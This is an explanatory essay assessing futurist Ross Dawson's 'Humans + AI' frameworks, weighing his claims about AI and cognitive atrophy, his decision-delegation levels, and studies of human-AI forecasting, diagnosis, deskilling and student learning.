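# Ross Dawson on AI, better thinking and the loss of mental skills

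## Who is Ross Dawson, and what does he say AI does to human thinking?

Ross Dawson is a futurist, keynote speaker and strategy adviser who writes about how people can use artificial intelligence (AI) to think and decide better. He has written five business books and chairs the Advanced Human Technologies group of companies. He calls his approach Humans + AI, which means designing work so that people and AI do more together than apart and people become more capable in the process. Much of his writing on the subject since late 2022 concerns large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, which learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. He holds that LLMs can strengthen or weaken a person's thinking, depending mostly on how people build and use them.

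Dawson publishes in short forms: a newsletter, podcast episodes, talks and one-page diagrams that he calls frameworks. They contain definitions and advice but almost no measurements, so testing his claims means relying on other people's experiments.

### From information overload to AI

Dawson worked on information overload before he turned to LLMs. His book *Thriving on Overload* (2022) is a guide to coping with more information than anyone can read, using five "powers": purpose, framing, filtering, attention and synthesis. The interviews he recorded for it became a podcast with the same title. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the book. In *HAI Launch episode* (2025), Dawson recalls that he soon came up with the phrase "Humans + AI" to bring together work that went back, in some ways, a couple of decades. He renamed the podcast Amplifying Cognition, and then, on 30 April 2025, Humans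 + AI.

He explained how the two subjects connect in a 2023 interview, *Ross Dawson on Humans + AI, amplifying cognition, thinking tools*. He said people need better techniques for making sense of unlimited information with finite brains. AI can help filter the information and suggest ways to frame a problem. But if people and AI each have a part to play, people have to be good at theirs, and using AI a lot does not ensure that they are.

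Dawson advises people to do what they do best, but his view of what that includes has changed over the years. In the book, he treated synthesis, or combining ideas into a whole, as something only humans do. Six months later, he allowed that generative AI could arguably do some of it, but said it was still "a million miles away" from grasping what a new connection means for a person or a society. By July 2026, in the newsletter *Frontier models, AI Capabilities Spiral, cognitive prostheses, aligning agent work, and more*, he described long stretches of work with the Fable 5 model in which he did more than he had ever been able to.

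### What he sells

Dawson earns money from this subject in several ways. He sells executives *AI-Augmented Thinking and Decision-Making* as a one-hour session, a workshop or a longer course, and promises to teach them to amplify their thinking with AI "rather than delegate it". He has given keynotes and strategy sessions in 35 countries. He runs an online community, and his companies make software, including a strategy platform called Fraxios. In a 2025 podcast episode, *Ross Dawson on Levels of Humans + AI in Organizations*, he announced a tool for "thinking workflows" and told listeners they were already part of a movement called Humans + AI.

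All of this business depends on the assumption that using AI well is a skill Dawson can teach. His course would have no purpose if LLMs either dulled the mind however people used them or sharpened it automatically. He therefore has a commercial reason to prefer his position, which lies between the two. That is a reason to watch which findings he passes on and how firmly he states them, though it does not make the position wrong, and plenty of people with nothing to sell hold it too. He is open about part of this. In the 2025 launch episode, he described his mission as being as positive as possible about what people and AI could do together, while acknowledging the risks and leaving others to concentrate on them.

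Dawson's newsletters include bad news, some of it unwelcome to companies that have just installed AI. They also include favourable reactions to his work. In March 2026, he reported in *Human-AI collaboration, thinking with machines, cognitive impact, decision architectures, and more* that several people at a keynote had told him they had never felt so positive about AI's potential. The host was the software company Asana, which was announcing its own AI agents at the event. The reaction is evidence that he speaks well, but it counts for very little as support for his views.

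### The central claim

The core of Dawson's argument appears in a 2025 newsletter, *Humans + AI Capability Spiral, AI for mental health, metacognitive agents*. He argues, roughly, that people can do the same task with the same model in very different ways, and only some of those ways keep them thinking. The effects on them therefore differ too, and at the bad end he names "dependence and cognitive atrophy". Which way a person works depends on their intentions, their habits and the tool's design. People can change all of these, so in his account the harm is real but avoidable.

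Independent evidence supports the first half of that chain. *Is AI making us stupid?*, a short review by four psychologists (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), describes different ways a student could use AI on a maths problem. The student could have the AI submit the answer, have it answer and then review the solution, ask for an explanation as well, or ask only for a hint about how to begin. The reviewers expect each use to affect the student differently. They also cite an experiment in which high-school students did worse on a later test after practising with a chatbot that would solve the problems for them, but not after practising with a version built to act as a tutor.

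The second half is less well supported, particularly the role Dawson gives to intent. He writes that outcomes are "significantly driven by our intent", but in the school experiment the difference between the two AI groups came from the design of the tool. This supports what Dawson says about design, but it is little evidence of whether a well-meaning person with an ordinary chatbot can avoid the damage through resolve. Dawson's courses are based on the assumption that people can learn to hand work to AI selectively with little harm to their own minds, which Cash and colleagues list as an open question.

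Dawson also proposes judging our use of LLMs by whether it increases our own understanding, which he ranks well above gaining knowledge. He makes this case in a spring 2026 newsletter, *AI for better understanding, building a Humans + AI brain*, setting aside the long argument over whether LLMs themselves understand anything. He contrasts a colleague who pastes in AI answers unread with one who uses AI to stress-test their own reasoning. Only the second is likely to understand more as a result.

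This is a good question to ask oneself after an afternoon's work, but it is an incomplete measure because Dawson does not say how anyone would check the answer, and people are poor judges of it. A researcher named Shaw described a cautionary example to Knowledge at Wharton. Participants answering logic and reasoning questions could use ChatGPT if they liked, and they consulted it more than half the time. When the experimenters made it give a wrong answer, those who consulted it adopted that answer over 80% of the time. Shaw added that people who rely on AI in this way become more confident in their answers. Such people would probably report that the AI had helped them understand.

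### Augmentation, offloading and lost skill

Writers on this subject, Dawson included, use several words loosely that need keeping apart.

*Cognitive augmentation* means using a tool to think or decide better than you would without it. In a February 2025 post on how organisations use AI agents, Dawson (2025) distinguishes it from two other ways of getting value from AI, automation and productivity. In an insurance office, for example, software that settles small claims by itself is automation. If the software sorts the mail and a claims handler makes the decisions, the work is sensibly divided, and Dawson calls the gain productivity. If the software produces arguments against the handler's provisional decision and she notices a clause she had missed, that is augmentation, because it has extended what she can do.

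*Cognitive offloading* is handing a mental task to a tool to save effort. People have done it with calculators, satellite navigation and search engines, and there is nothing wrong with it in itself. A claims handler who lets a spreadsheet add up a claim has more attention left for the clause.

*Deskilling* is losing a skill, or never gaining it, because a tool does the work that would have exercised it. Cash and colleagues treat these as two processes, decay and failed acquisition. Both happen because skills need practice. They also separate skills, such as arithmetic or flying a plane, from basic abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, which they suspect are harder to erode. Dawson's phrase "cognitive atrophy" doesn't make this distinction. It is much better supported as a warning that people will get worse at the particular things they stop doing than as a warning about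 the mind in general.

*Over-reliance* means accepting AI output when checking it or using one's own judgment would have given a better result, as the people in Shaw's experiments did. It affects the current decision, whereas deskilling affects what the person can do later. For example, a tired expert who accepts a wrong answer has over-relied on the tool without losing any skill.

### The Spectrum of Cognitive Impact

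In his newsletter of 8 November 2025, Dawson introduced the diagram that sums up his view, the Spectrum of Cognitive Impact of AI. Its eight levels run from "cognitive corruption" to "cognitive enhancement". He writes that each level results from AI and interface design combined with how people use the tools. He intends the diagram to help people move up the levels. Designers can ask which level a product encourages, and users can ask which level best describes their use of AI over the past week. He has since recommended it for auditing a team's habits. A separate diagram, the Capabilities Spiral, classifies ways of working with AI rather than the outcomes.

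By March 2026, Dawson had condensed his eight levels to four for keynotes. In this version, AI's effect on thinking can be negative, neutral, "positive with AI use", or "positive after (but not with) AI use". The last label is awkwardly worded, but it seems to mean that the benefit shows when the person is working without the AI.

To see the difference between Dawson's top two levels, suppose an analyst writes reports that her manager would mark at 6 out of 10. She starts using an LLM to find gaps in her argument, and her next report earns an 8. That is the second-highest level, a positive effect with AI use. A month later she has to write about a new subject without AI. If she earns a 6, the improvement depended on using the LLM. If she earns a 7, she has reached the top level because she has kept some of the improvement, perhaps by getting into the habit of asking which assumption would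 undermine her argument if it were wrong.

The 8 is the analyst's *assisted performance*, how well she does with the AI. The later mark is her *unaided performance*, how well she does afterwards without it. Most claims that AI makes people better at their jobs are about assisted performance, while most worries about AI and the mind are about unaided performance. A study that measures only one of them cannot settle an argument about the other.

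She might also earn a 5. She has let the model look for the gaps for so long that she no longer looks herself, so her reports are better than ever but she is worse at writing them. Among the four levels, her case is "positive with AI use" if judged by the report and "negative" if judged by what she can do alone. Dawson's keynote version puts both measures on one scale even though they can move in opposite directions, and no level clearly fits the combination that worries people most, better work and weaker skills. This happened in the school experiment, where students with the answer-giving chatbot did better than their classmates in practice and worse in the test. An earlier scheme, Harvard Business Review's *A Sports Analogy for Understanding Different Ways to Use AI*, handles the case more neatly. It compares AI tools to steroids, running shoes and a coach, with steroids representing a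 short-term lift that leaves the athlete worse off.

People who are still learning can improve while using AI, but less than they would have without it. Suppose a student's unaided mark rises from 3 to 5 after she practises with AI, but similar students who practised without it reach 6. The tool has left her a point lower than she would otherwise be. Comparing her mark only with her earlier one would miss this, so a fair test needs a group that never had the AI.

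Dawson thinks it is important to test people without AI. In July 2026 he shared the story of a Brown University professor who suspected heavy AI use and moved the final exam to a handwritten, in-person format. Scores were roughly half the coursework marks. Dawson commented that assessment is "where the deskilling question finally gets an answer". The story suggests that people can perform much worse without AI than with it. It does not show that AI caused anyone to lose a skill or fail to gain one, because a handwritten exam is a different task from coursework and the comparison he reports includes no class that studied without AI.

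### People and AI changing each other

The levels describe an effect at one moment, but Dawson also makes a claim about the longer run, which he calls human-AI coevolution. The glossary in *Humans plus AI Frameworks* (Dawson, 2024) defines it as machines learning from humans while people learn from and adapt to AI "in a virtuous cycle", so the definition assumes a good outcome. Dawson was more guarded in *Human-AI coevolution, tacit knowledge in AI strategy, mental models for effective AI use*, written in October 2025 after a keynote in Dubai. He wrote that the tools people create are rapidly changing human cognition and identity, and that people must be deliberate about the process, "otherwise we might not like who we become". He wants action on the design of AI systems, on people's mindset and capabilities, and on social systems, and he adds that the right intent can lead to a good outcome.

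Dawson gives no measure of how fast this is happening, and "evolving" overstates it. It is easier to accept the more modest claim that people's current habits with AI change how they will later decide to use it. An analyst who has not built an argument from scratch for a year will find it harder to do, and so will hand more of the work to AI. Dawson makes a similar point about the human in the loop, the common arrangement in which a person gives final approval to an AI's decision. He thinks this arrangement gradually wears down the judgment that the approver needs.

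If he is right about that, good intentions protect people less than he suggests, because the habit affects the judgment they would need to notice the problem. Nobody yet knows how strong the effect is over a working life. Cash and colleagues list the consequences of offloading mental work to AI for years or decades among the open questions.

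## How does he think people and AI should share a decision, and do they decide better together?

Dawson thinks people should begin any decision by choosing how much of it to give to AI, before working out who does what. This rule comes from his *Framework*, a one-page scheme of twelve delegation levels that he has developed with clients and still treats as unfinished. He expects nearly every decision to involve AI soon. If he is right, people who never choose a level will get whatever level their software sets.

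### The twelve levels

People make the decision at levels 1 to 6, with AI contributing in different ways, and AI makes it from level 7. People check individual cases at levels 7 and 8, deal only with unusual ones at 9 and 10, monitor the process at 11, and have no part at 12.

| Level | Who does what | Dawson's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human only | People decide without AI | Personal healthcare choices; allocating humanitarian aid |
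| 2. Human with AI red-teaming | People decide; AI attacks their plan to find its weak points | Testing a proposed business strategy |
| 3. Humans + AI collaboration | People and AI work through the decision together | A board exploring options and scenarios for a major strategic choice |
| 4. AI input: reasoning | AI supplies arguments and explanations; people decide | Proposals for a company's environmental and social programmes |
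| 5. AI input: analytics | AI supplies data analysis; people decide | Dividing a marketing budget among channels |
| 6. AI recommendation | AI proposes an action; people approve it or treat it as one input | An investment portfolio for a retail customer |
| 7. AI with human in the loop | AI decides; people add to, refine or change its decisions along the way | Predicting which machines need maintenance |
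| 8. AI with human approval | AI decides; nothing happens until a person approves | Changing suppliers |
| 9. Conditional autonomy | AI decides in normal conditions and passes anomalies to people | Answering customer enquiries |
| 10. AI with exceptions | AI decides within a set scope and passes the rest to people | Managing customers' payments, with overdue bills and disputes going to staff |
| 11. AI with oversight | AI decides; people monitor the process and the results | Ordering stock |
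| 12. Full AI delegation | AI decides alone | Managing traffic flow |

The levels rank how much authority the AI has, so an AI at level 2 might do a lot of work looking for faults in a plan and still have no say in the outcome. Some nearby levels are hard to tell apart in practice. When a manager clicks "accept" on a change of supplier, she could be approving a recommendation (level 6) or releasing a decision the AI has already made (level 8), and her screen might look the same either way.

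Dawson's favourite boardroom examples are near the top of the table. In an interview with the podcast Don't Stop Us Now, he described the red-teaming of major investment decisions, in which an AI looks for what is wrong with a proposal. He also described a "board advisor" at the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, an AI system that listens to the directors' conversation and identifies critical issues they may have overlooked. Some boards have tried the idea, but we can't tell from these examples whether they made better decisions.

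### Choosing a level

Ross Dawson's *Humans + AI*, a companion set of decision structures, lists seven factors that bear on the use of AI: the decision's complexity, impact, frequency and clarity, how much data is available, how volatile the conditions are, and how quickly someone must decide. He gives no weights or thresholds. The natural reading is that decisions suit delegation when they are frequent, clear, low-stakes and backed by plenty of data, but not when they are rare, unclear and consequential. Time pressure can override the other factors, since a person cannot, for example, approve a card payment in a fraction of a second.

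He then divides the decision into six stages and gives people and AI a role in each. Suppose the board of a company that makes irrigation pumps is deciding whether to start selling in Vietnam. The choice is complex, expensive and unlikely to come up again soon, and the company has little data of its own on the country. The directors therefore choose level 3 and add a round of red-teaming.

- **Becoming aware of the decision.** The AI picks up a trend, such as rising demand for pumps in the region. The directors judge whether it matters to their strategy.
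- **Defining it.** The directors set the scope and objectives, including how much they could afford to lose. The AI analyses the context and identifies what the answer depends on, such as tariffs and distributors' margins.
- **Generating options.** Both contribute. The directors bring differing outlooks, and the AI adds options and predictions, perhaps suggesting a licensing deal that nobody had raised.
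- **Assessing the options.** The AI analyses the data and may recommend a course. The directors apply their own judgment, and ask the AI to argue against the option they prefer.
- **Deciding.** The directors vote, drawing on their experience and the AI's input.
- **Following up.** The AI analyses the results while the directors monitor and review them.

If the company goes ahead, smaller decisions follow, and each needs its own level. Stock orders for the Vietnamese warehouse might run at level 11 and customer enquiries at level 9. Dawson also asks who is responsible for a decision, whether anyone can explain it, what data and models it relies on, and how people will find and correct bias. The directors are clearly responsible for the pump company's decision to go ahead, but it is harder to say who is responsible for the stock orders.

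### The trouble with final approval

In spring 2026 Dawson went further and argued that putting a human in the loop only to give final approval is "usually (though not always)" the wrong structure, partly because he expects the approver's judgment to weaken.

For example, a manager who approves an AI's supplier changes might read the first fifty closely, find nothing wrong and start to skim. After a year, she would be out of practice at comparing suppliers and less likely to notice when the AI has chosen a bad one.

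Some evidence supports the first step. *TeamBench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of AI agents, included 40 sessions with human participants. People working alone worked through the task directly, while those paired with AI agents often came to approve the agents' work quickly. But a person can approve work carelessly in one session and still have good judgment, so the sessions do not show the slower decline Dawson describes.

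Dawson's own scheme includes final human approval, the role he criticises. Level 8 is human approval, and one of the four "decision archetypes" in his decision structures goes straight from AI recommendation to human approval. This can be consistent with his criticism, because he qualifies it with "usually" and presents the levels as options without claiming they are equally good. Level 7, which he labels "human-in-the-loop", is broader than final approval because people can add to and change the AI's decisions along the way.

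Dawson's seven factors describe the decision but not its effect on the person who approves it. By those factors, a frequent, clear decision with plenty of data looks ideal for level 8, yet frequent and nearly always correct recommendations would lead the approver to stop reading them. If Dawson's 2026 argument is right, he needs an eighth factor for how making the decision this way hundreds of times affects the approver.

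### The forecasting experiment

Dawson's boldest claim for joint decisions is the title of a 2024 article, *Humans + AI forecasting far outperforms either alone*. He bases it on an experiment that Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-augmented predictions*.

In November 2023 the researchers asked people recruited online to forecast six numbers that would be known by the end of December, including the dollar's value in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea. They analysed answers from 991 people, randomly assigned to three groups. One group had a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, and was told to reason like a superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record at prediction). Another had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often such things usually happen). The control group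 had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts at all. Everyone had to send at least one message, and could then use the chatbot as much as they liked.

The first version of *AI-Augmented Predictions* reported that both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved accuracy by 23% compared with the control group, which is the figure Dawson cites. The revised version puts the improvement at 24% to 28%. People with the biased assistant had slightly smaller errors than people with the good one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

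Dawson called the biased-model result "a wonderful illustration" of Humans + AI, because it suggested that AI can stimulate useful thinking even when its own answers are poor. But the tie depended heavily on one question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network. Many participants seem to have confused this figure with the price of a bitcoin and guessed far too low. The biased assistant's users guessed much higher, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant gap. On the rouble question, people with the biased assistant did worse than the control group. So the quality of the advice mattered, although even the biased assistant's users beat the control group overall.

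Dawson also wrote that people "with a superforecaster pedigree" gained about as much as less experienced forecasters, but the experiment had no group of superforecasters. The researchers used a few short questions to split ordinary participants into a better and a worse half, and warned that this could not identify consistently excellent forecasters.

The bigger problem is the word "either" in Dawson's title, because no group in the study forecast without a chatbot, and the researchers did not score the AI's own forecasts against those of the people using it. They found that people forecast better with a strong assistant than with a weak one that refuses to forecast. They acknowledge that an assistant could make people less accurate than they would be with no chatbot, though they think this unlikely. Dawson based his claim that the pair beats the AI on LLMs being bad at forecasting by themselves.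 He wrote that they "severely underperform humans if compared directly".

### AI forecasters in 2026

That was a fair description in 2024, but it no longer is. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won. The bots scored -11.3 in the third quarter of 2024 and -20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of -0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

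Other results point the same way. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) retracts a year-old claim that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but also cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which announced in July that AI agents had probably matched skilled humans on its own benchmark.

Most of these contests test predictions of whether something will happen. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers do not yet know how well AI answers conditional questions, which are about what will follow if something else happens first. This gap matters a good deal for boards such as the pump company's, whose directors want to know what will happen to profits if they enter Vietnam and if they stay out.

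### Is the pair better than its better half?

Doing better with AI than without it is a fairly low standard for people to meet. A poor chess player who copies a computer's moves will play far better but add nothing to the computer's play. Dawson's title sets a higher standard, which is that people and AI together do better than either does alone.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, applied this higher test to 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did significantly worse than the better of the two. MIT Sloan says combinations were most promising where people outperformed the AI, and in content creation tasks. Where the AI was better, giving people the final decision tended to make the results worse. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I.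 are Useful*, gives the example of spotting fake reviews, where AI alone was right 73% of the time and adding a human decision-maker lowered the accuracy.

These experiments used older AI systems, so the average is a poor guide to how any particular team would do today. The more useful pattern in the results is that a person with a veto helps if they can tell when the AI is wrong, and does damage if they overrule it when it is right.

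Newer work confirms that people and AI together can outperform either alone, at least on tasks chosen for the purpose. In *CentaurEval*, a set of coding problems designed to need both human reasoning and AI speed, AI alone solved 0.67%, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. Because the designers picked problems that neither could easily solve alone, the result doesn't show how often ordinary work calls for such teamwork.

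Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested in *CentaurBench* whether the AI that does a job best is also the best at helping someone else do it. They had various models write guidance for a weaker "worker" on seven realistic tasks, then compared the results with the same models' own work on those tasks. The model that did best by itself was not the best helper on five of the seven tasks. On three tasks the worker did better without help, and only one model's guidance improved the worker's results on average.

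Dawson featured this benchmark in his newsletter of 23 August 2026, and it supports his view that helping with a task is different from doing it. But it isn't evidence about people, because the worker was another AI model and AI models judged the output. A human worker might ignore bad guidance that a weak model would follow, or might follow it more confidently.

### What if the AI is simply better?

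If people help mainly where they are better than the AI, they should help less as AI improves. Schoenegger and colleagues raised this possibility about their own result and compared it to chess. They noted that people were much stronger than computers before 1994, that a person working with a computer could make the key difference for the next ten years, and that computers were much stronger after that. They expected human forecasters to stop helping too if AI came to outperform people at most of the relevant skills.

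Medical diagnosis may be moving in that direction. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system coordinates several AI agents to imitate a panel of doctors questioning a patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%.

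Specialists, who would normally handle the hardest cases, took no part in the comparison, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 noted in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). The cases were also simulations, so the study did not measure patient outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes clear. Most important for Dawson, Microsoft compared doctors with AI but did not test the two together, so the results do not directly show whether a doctor using MAI-DxO would beat MAI-DxO alone. They do make it harder to assume so, because a generalist who is right 36% of the time will have trouble knowing when to overrule a system that is right 83% of the time.

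The best reply is that a weaker partner can still help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose an AI's forecasts typically miss by 1 unit and a person's by 2, neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated. A plain average would typically miss by about 1.12, which is worse than the AI alone. But giving the AI's forecast 80% of the weight and the person's 20% reduces the typical miss to about 0.89, which is better than either alone.

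By the same arithmetic, the person adds less as their errors become more correlated with the AI's, and in this example the benefit disappears once the correlation reaches 0.5. If the person's typical error were four times the AI's, pooling would gain at most about 3% with unrelated errors, and a correlation of 0.25 would eliminate that gain. So the objection is right that the person adds less as the AI's lead grows, but someone who is worse than the AI can still improve the result.

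Researchers have found this effect in medicine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that mixed doctors and AI systems were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only AI systems, because doctors and AI made systematically different errors that partly cancelled out. Nobody has yet shown that this holds for a system as strong as MAI-DxO.

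How the two combine their views also matters. A person who sees the AI's answer first tends to repeat its mistakes, so their opinion adds little. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 improved their accuracy by 17% to 28% after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked even better. This gives Dawson another reason to dislike final approval, and it applies even before anyone has lost any judgment. It also supports his level 2, where people must have their own plan before the AI criticises it.

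These findings suggest that the choice of level should depend heavily on whether the person or the AI is better at the particular decision, and on whether they tend to make different mistakes. Neither is among Dawson's seven factors. His rule can easily take both into account, because it allows people to move a decision from one level to another as AI improves. But his claim that the pair far outperforms either alone cannot, because it would have to hold whether the person or the AI is stronger.

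There are also reasons other than accuracy to keep a decision with people. Dawson reserves level 1 for decisions with a high human impact, and his example, personal healthcare choices, involves two kinds of question. What disease a patient has is a factual question, and refusing all help from AI in answering it could mean a worse diagnosis. Whether to accept a risky operation for the chance of a longer life depends on what the patient values, and an AI's better record at diagnosis does not entitle it to make that choice.

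## How does he think AI weakens thinking, and how strong is the evidence?

Dawson's warnings are brief and usually conditional. In 2025 he wrote that the value of working with AI can be negative "if it leads to dependence and cognitive atrophy". In his spring 2026 newsletter, he warned about the colleague who pastes in AI answers without reading them. In July 2026 he wrote that today's AI gains "draw down a stock of human expertise nobody is replenishing". His 12 July issue included an interview on "cognitive surrender", and deskilling was among the topics on 16 August.

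These warnings mix three claims: people think less while they are using AI, they lose skills they had, and they never acquire skills they would otherwise have learned. A translator who sends off a machine's draft unread is thinking less today, though she may still translate well. If she is slow to translate a contract by herself two years later, she has lost some skill. Her new assistant, who has never translated a page without the machine, never acquired that skill. Evidence that the translator is thinking less today is little help in predicting what either of them will be able to do in two years.

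### Thinking less while using AI

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 knowledge workers how they used generative AI. According to the business magazine Raconteur, those with more confidence in the tools were less inclined to steer or monitor them, especially when the stakes seemed low. Sceptics did more critical thinking of their own. The researchers warned that the habit could lead to "diminished independent problem-solving".

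That warning is a prediction, because the survey recorded only what people said about their own behaviour. People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their work. *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous review submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, cites a trial in which experienced programmers using early-2025 AI tools were 19% slower but thought they were 20% faster. Rebecca Hinds of Asana argued in Raconteur that such studies also lack a baseline for how much workers think without AI. Her employer sells AI agents, but she is right about this. Checking unimportant work less carefully is also sensible.

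Experiments on cognitive surrender give much firmer evidence. The term comes from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, and You Are Not So Smart's *How to maintain your critical thinking and avoid cognitive surrender* (2026) defines it as "deference to AI without verification". Osmani's *Cognitive Surrender* (2026) distinguishes it from offloading, in which people still own the answer. When people surrender, they adopt the AI's answer and feel there is nothing left to check.

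They ran the experiments described earlier, in which people who consulted a rigged chatbot usually adopted its wrong answers. The experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to the HCL Review Podcast's *Cognitive Surrender in the Age of AI* (2026). Because the experimenters controlled when the chatbot was wrong, they could see its mistakes turn up in people's answers, which a survey can't show.

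The setting makes people look more gullible than they may be. ChatGPT usually gets short logic questions right, so participants had good reason to trust it, and the experimenters exploited that trust. The results are good evidence for Dawson's worry about pasted answers, but the experimenters measured reliance at the moment of answering, so the results don't show whether anyone reasoned worse the following week.

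Researchers at the MIT Media Lab had 54 people write essays over four months, either unaided, with a search engine or with ChatGPT, and recorded their brain activity with electrodes on the scalp. Their paper, *Cognitive Debt*, reports that the ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity, meaning less coordinated activity across the brain, in frequencies linked to focused attention and complex thought. They also felt less ownership of their essays and could not accurately recall what they had written.

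The lower brain activity in the recordings is unsurprising, because someone who isn't composing the sentences has less to do. It confirms that the person is doing less of the work during the task, but it is not a sign of damage.

More worryingly, when people who had been using ChatGPT switched to writing unaided, their brains still seemed less engaged. The researchers called this "cognitive debt". But this finding rests on only part of a small sample, and the people who had written unaided from the start had more practice at it, so the switchers may have lacked practice rather than been harmed.

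### Losing a skill

Michael Gerlich, a professor at the Swiss Business School, studied 666 people and found that those who offloaded more of their thinking scored much lower on critical thinking. The correlation was -0.75, where 0 means no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one. People who used AI more also tended to offload more, with a correlation of 0.72.

These correlations are very strong. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which here is about 56%. By comparison, *Cognitive Debt* reports correlations of -0.20 to -0.22 between lifetime use of satellite navigation and spatial memory, which correspond to 4% to 5% of the variation.

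Even a strong correlation doesn't show whether AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. People who find critical thinking hard may turn to AI more often. Age could also explain some of the relationship, because Gerlich's younger participants depended more on AI and scored lower, and young people may score lower for reasons unrelated to AI. Most importantly, Gerlich measured everyone only once, so he could not observe anyone losing a skill.

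Most of the research has this weakness. Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026), in *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, searched for evidence of harm and included 22 recent empirical papers on AI. All were single-time studies, and only two had any component lasting weeks. They also relied on self-reports more than research on older technologies did. Skills fade over months or years, so such studies would probably miss the loss even if it were common.

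A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland comes closest to showing this effect. Doctors use colonoscopies to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. As Cash and colleagues describe it, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool. Over the next three months, they had the tool for some patients but not others, and when they worked without it they found adenomas in 22.4%, a fall of about a fifth.

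This study measured unaided performance and tested it on real patients, two strengths the others lack. Cases were randomly assigned to the AI, so doctors could not have kept the easy ones for themselves. But all the doctors received the tool, so there was no comparison group. A change in the patients or the doctors' workload between the two periods could explain some of the fall.

Three months is also a short time for a doctor to lose a practised skill. The doctors may instead have got used to a machine that pointed out growths, and looked less hard when it was off. The adenoma is missed either way, but the remedy might differ, since a doctor who has lost the skill needs retraining, while one who has stopped concentrating may need a reminder. Cash and colleagues say researchers have yet to test refresher training.

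### Never gaining a skill

The evidence is stronger that AI can stop people from acquiring skills in the first place, partly because researchers can test this quickly. In the school experiment mentioned earlier, students practised maths with a chatbot that gave them answers and then did worse in the test. Cash and colleagues describe another example, in which people learned about a topic from either Google or an AI and then wrote advice for a friend without help. The AI group spent less time learning and learned less, and readers found their advice less helpful.

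A larger study suggests that the effect can last. Researchers followed more than 26,000 students aged roughly 12 to 18 in central China for 30 months. According to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*, six months after students began using AI, their homework scores had risen by 18%, their homework time had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, and their exam scores had fallen by 20%. The strongest students lost the most. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest. Still, one would expect this pattern if students learn from homework and stop doing it themselves.

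There is also contrary evidence from a study of 5,172 customer-support agents, described in The Slow Panic's *The Apprenticeship Cliff*. The agents' productivity rose by about 15% when they worked with an AI that suggested replies. When the system went down, those who had used it kept some of the improvement, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. Support work is narrower than mathematics, but the result refutes any claim that working with AI always stops people learning.

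### The Brown University exam

Dawson called the Brown University exam "a concrete measure" of how much apparent performance came from the AI model. His summary compares the final exam with coursework, but the earlier marks were also from an exam.

Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Humanity has chosen to become idiots’* that, after a mass shooting on campus, the economist Roberto Serrano let students in an advanced course take a closed-book midterm at home. The 86 students averaged 96, and 40 of them scored 100. In previous years the average had been between 65 and 80, and this exam was harder than usual. When the graders put the questions to ChatGPT, it answered one with the same convoluted argument that dozens of students had used, although there was a much simpler proof.

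Serrano moved the final to a supervised room. Only 59 students took it, 19 of them failed, and the average score was 48.6. Of the 27 students who had left, 22 had perfect midterm scores.

A student's mark can halve without any change in her ability. Suppose she understood enough in January to earn 48. She copies all her answers in March and gets 96, then works alone in May and gets 48. Serrano himself blames cheating, and says in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026) that it is "basically impossible" to find another explanation for the data.

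Earlier finals are a fairer comparison than the midterm. Duke Kunshan University's *AI × Learning* (2026) notes that their average had never fallen below 65, so this class did at least 16 points worse than any before it. Some of that gap might be because students used AI all term and learned little. But enrolment was about three times the usual number, and Serrano wonders whether the promise of take-home exams attracted the extra students. A class that signed up for easy marks would probably have done badly even before AI tools existed.

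Dawson's phrase is a roughly fair description of the midterm, where students seem to have earned many of their marks by using ChatGPT. But the exam can't establish whether AI weakened their skills, because nobody tested these students before they began using it.

### The missing juniors

Dawson's remark about the stock of expertise is a comment on Niam Yaraghi's argument in *Borrowed expertise* (Brookings, 2026). Yaraghi argues that people who learned their trade before AI get the most from it because they know what to ask and can tell when a confident answer is wrong. They acquired that judgment by working through problems on their own and having someone correct them. Firms now give much of this work to AI and hire fewer juniors, so fewer people will have that judgment when today's experts retire.

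Yaraghi cites an experiment with management consultants to show why judgment matters. AI improved their work on tasks it could handle, but the consultants who used it on a task beyond its ability did about 19 percentage points worse. They followed its wrong answers because they could not spot the errors.

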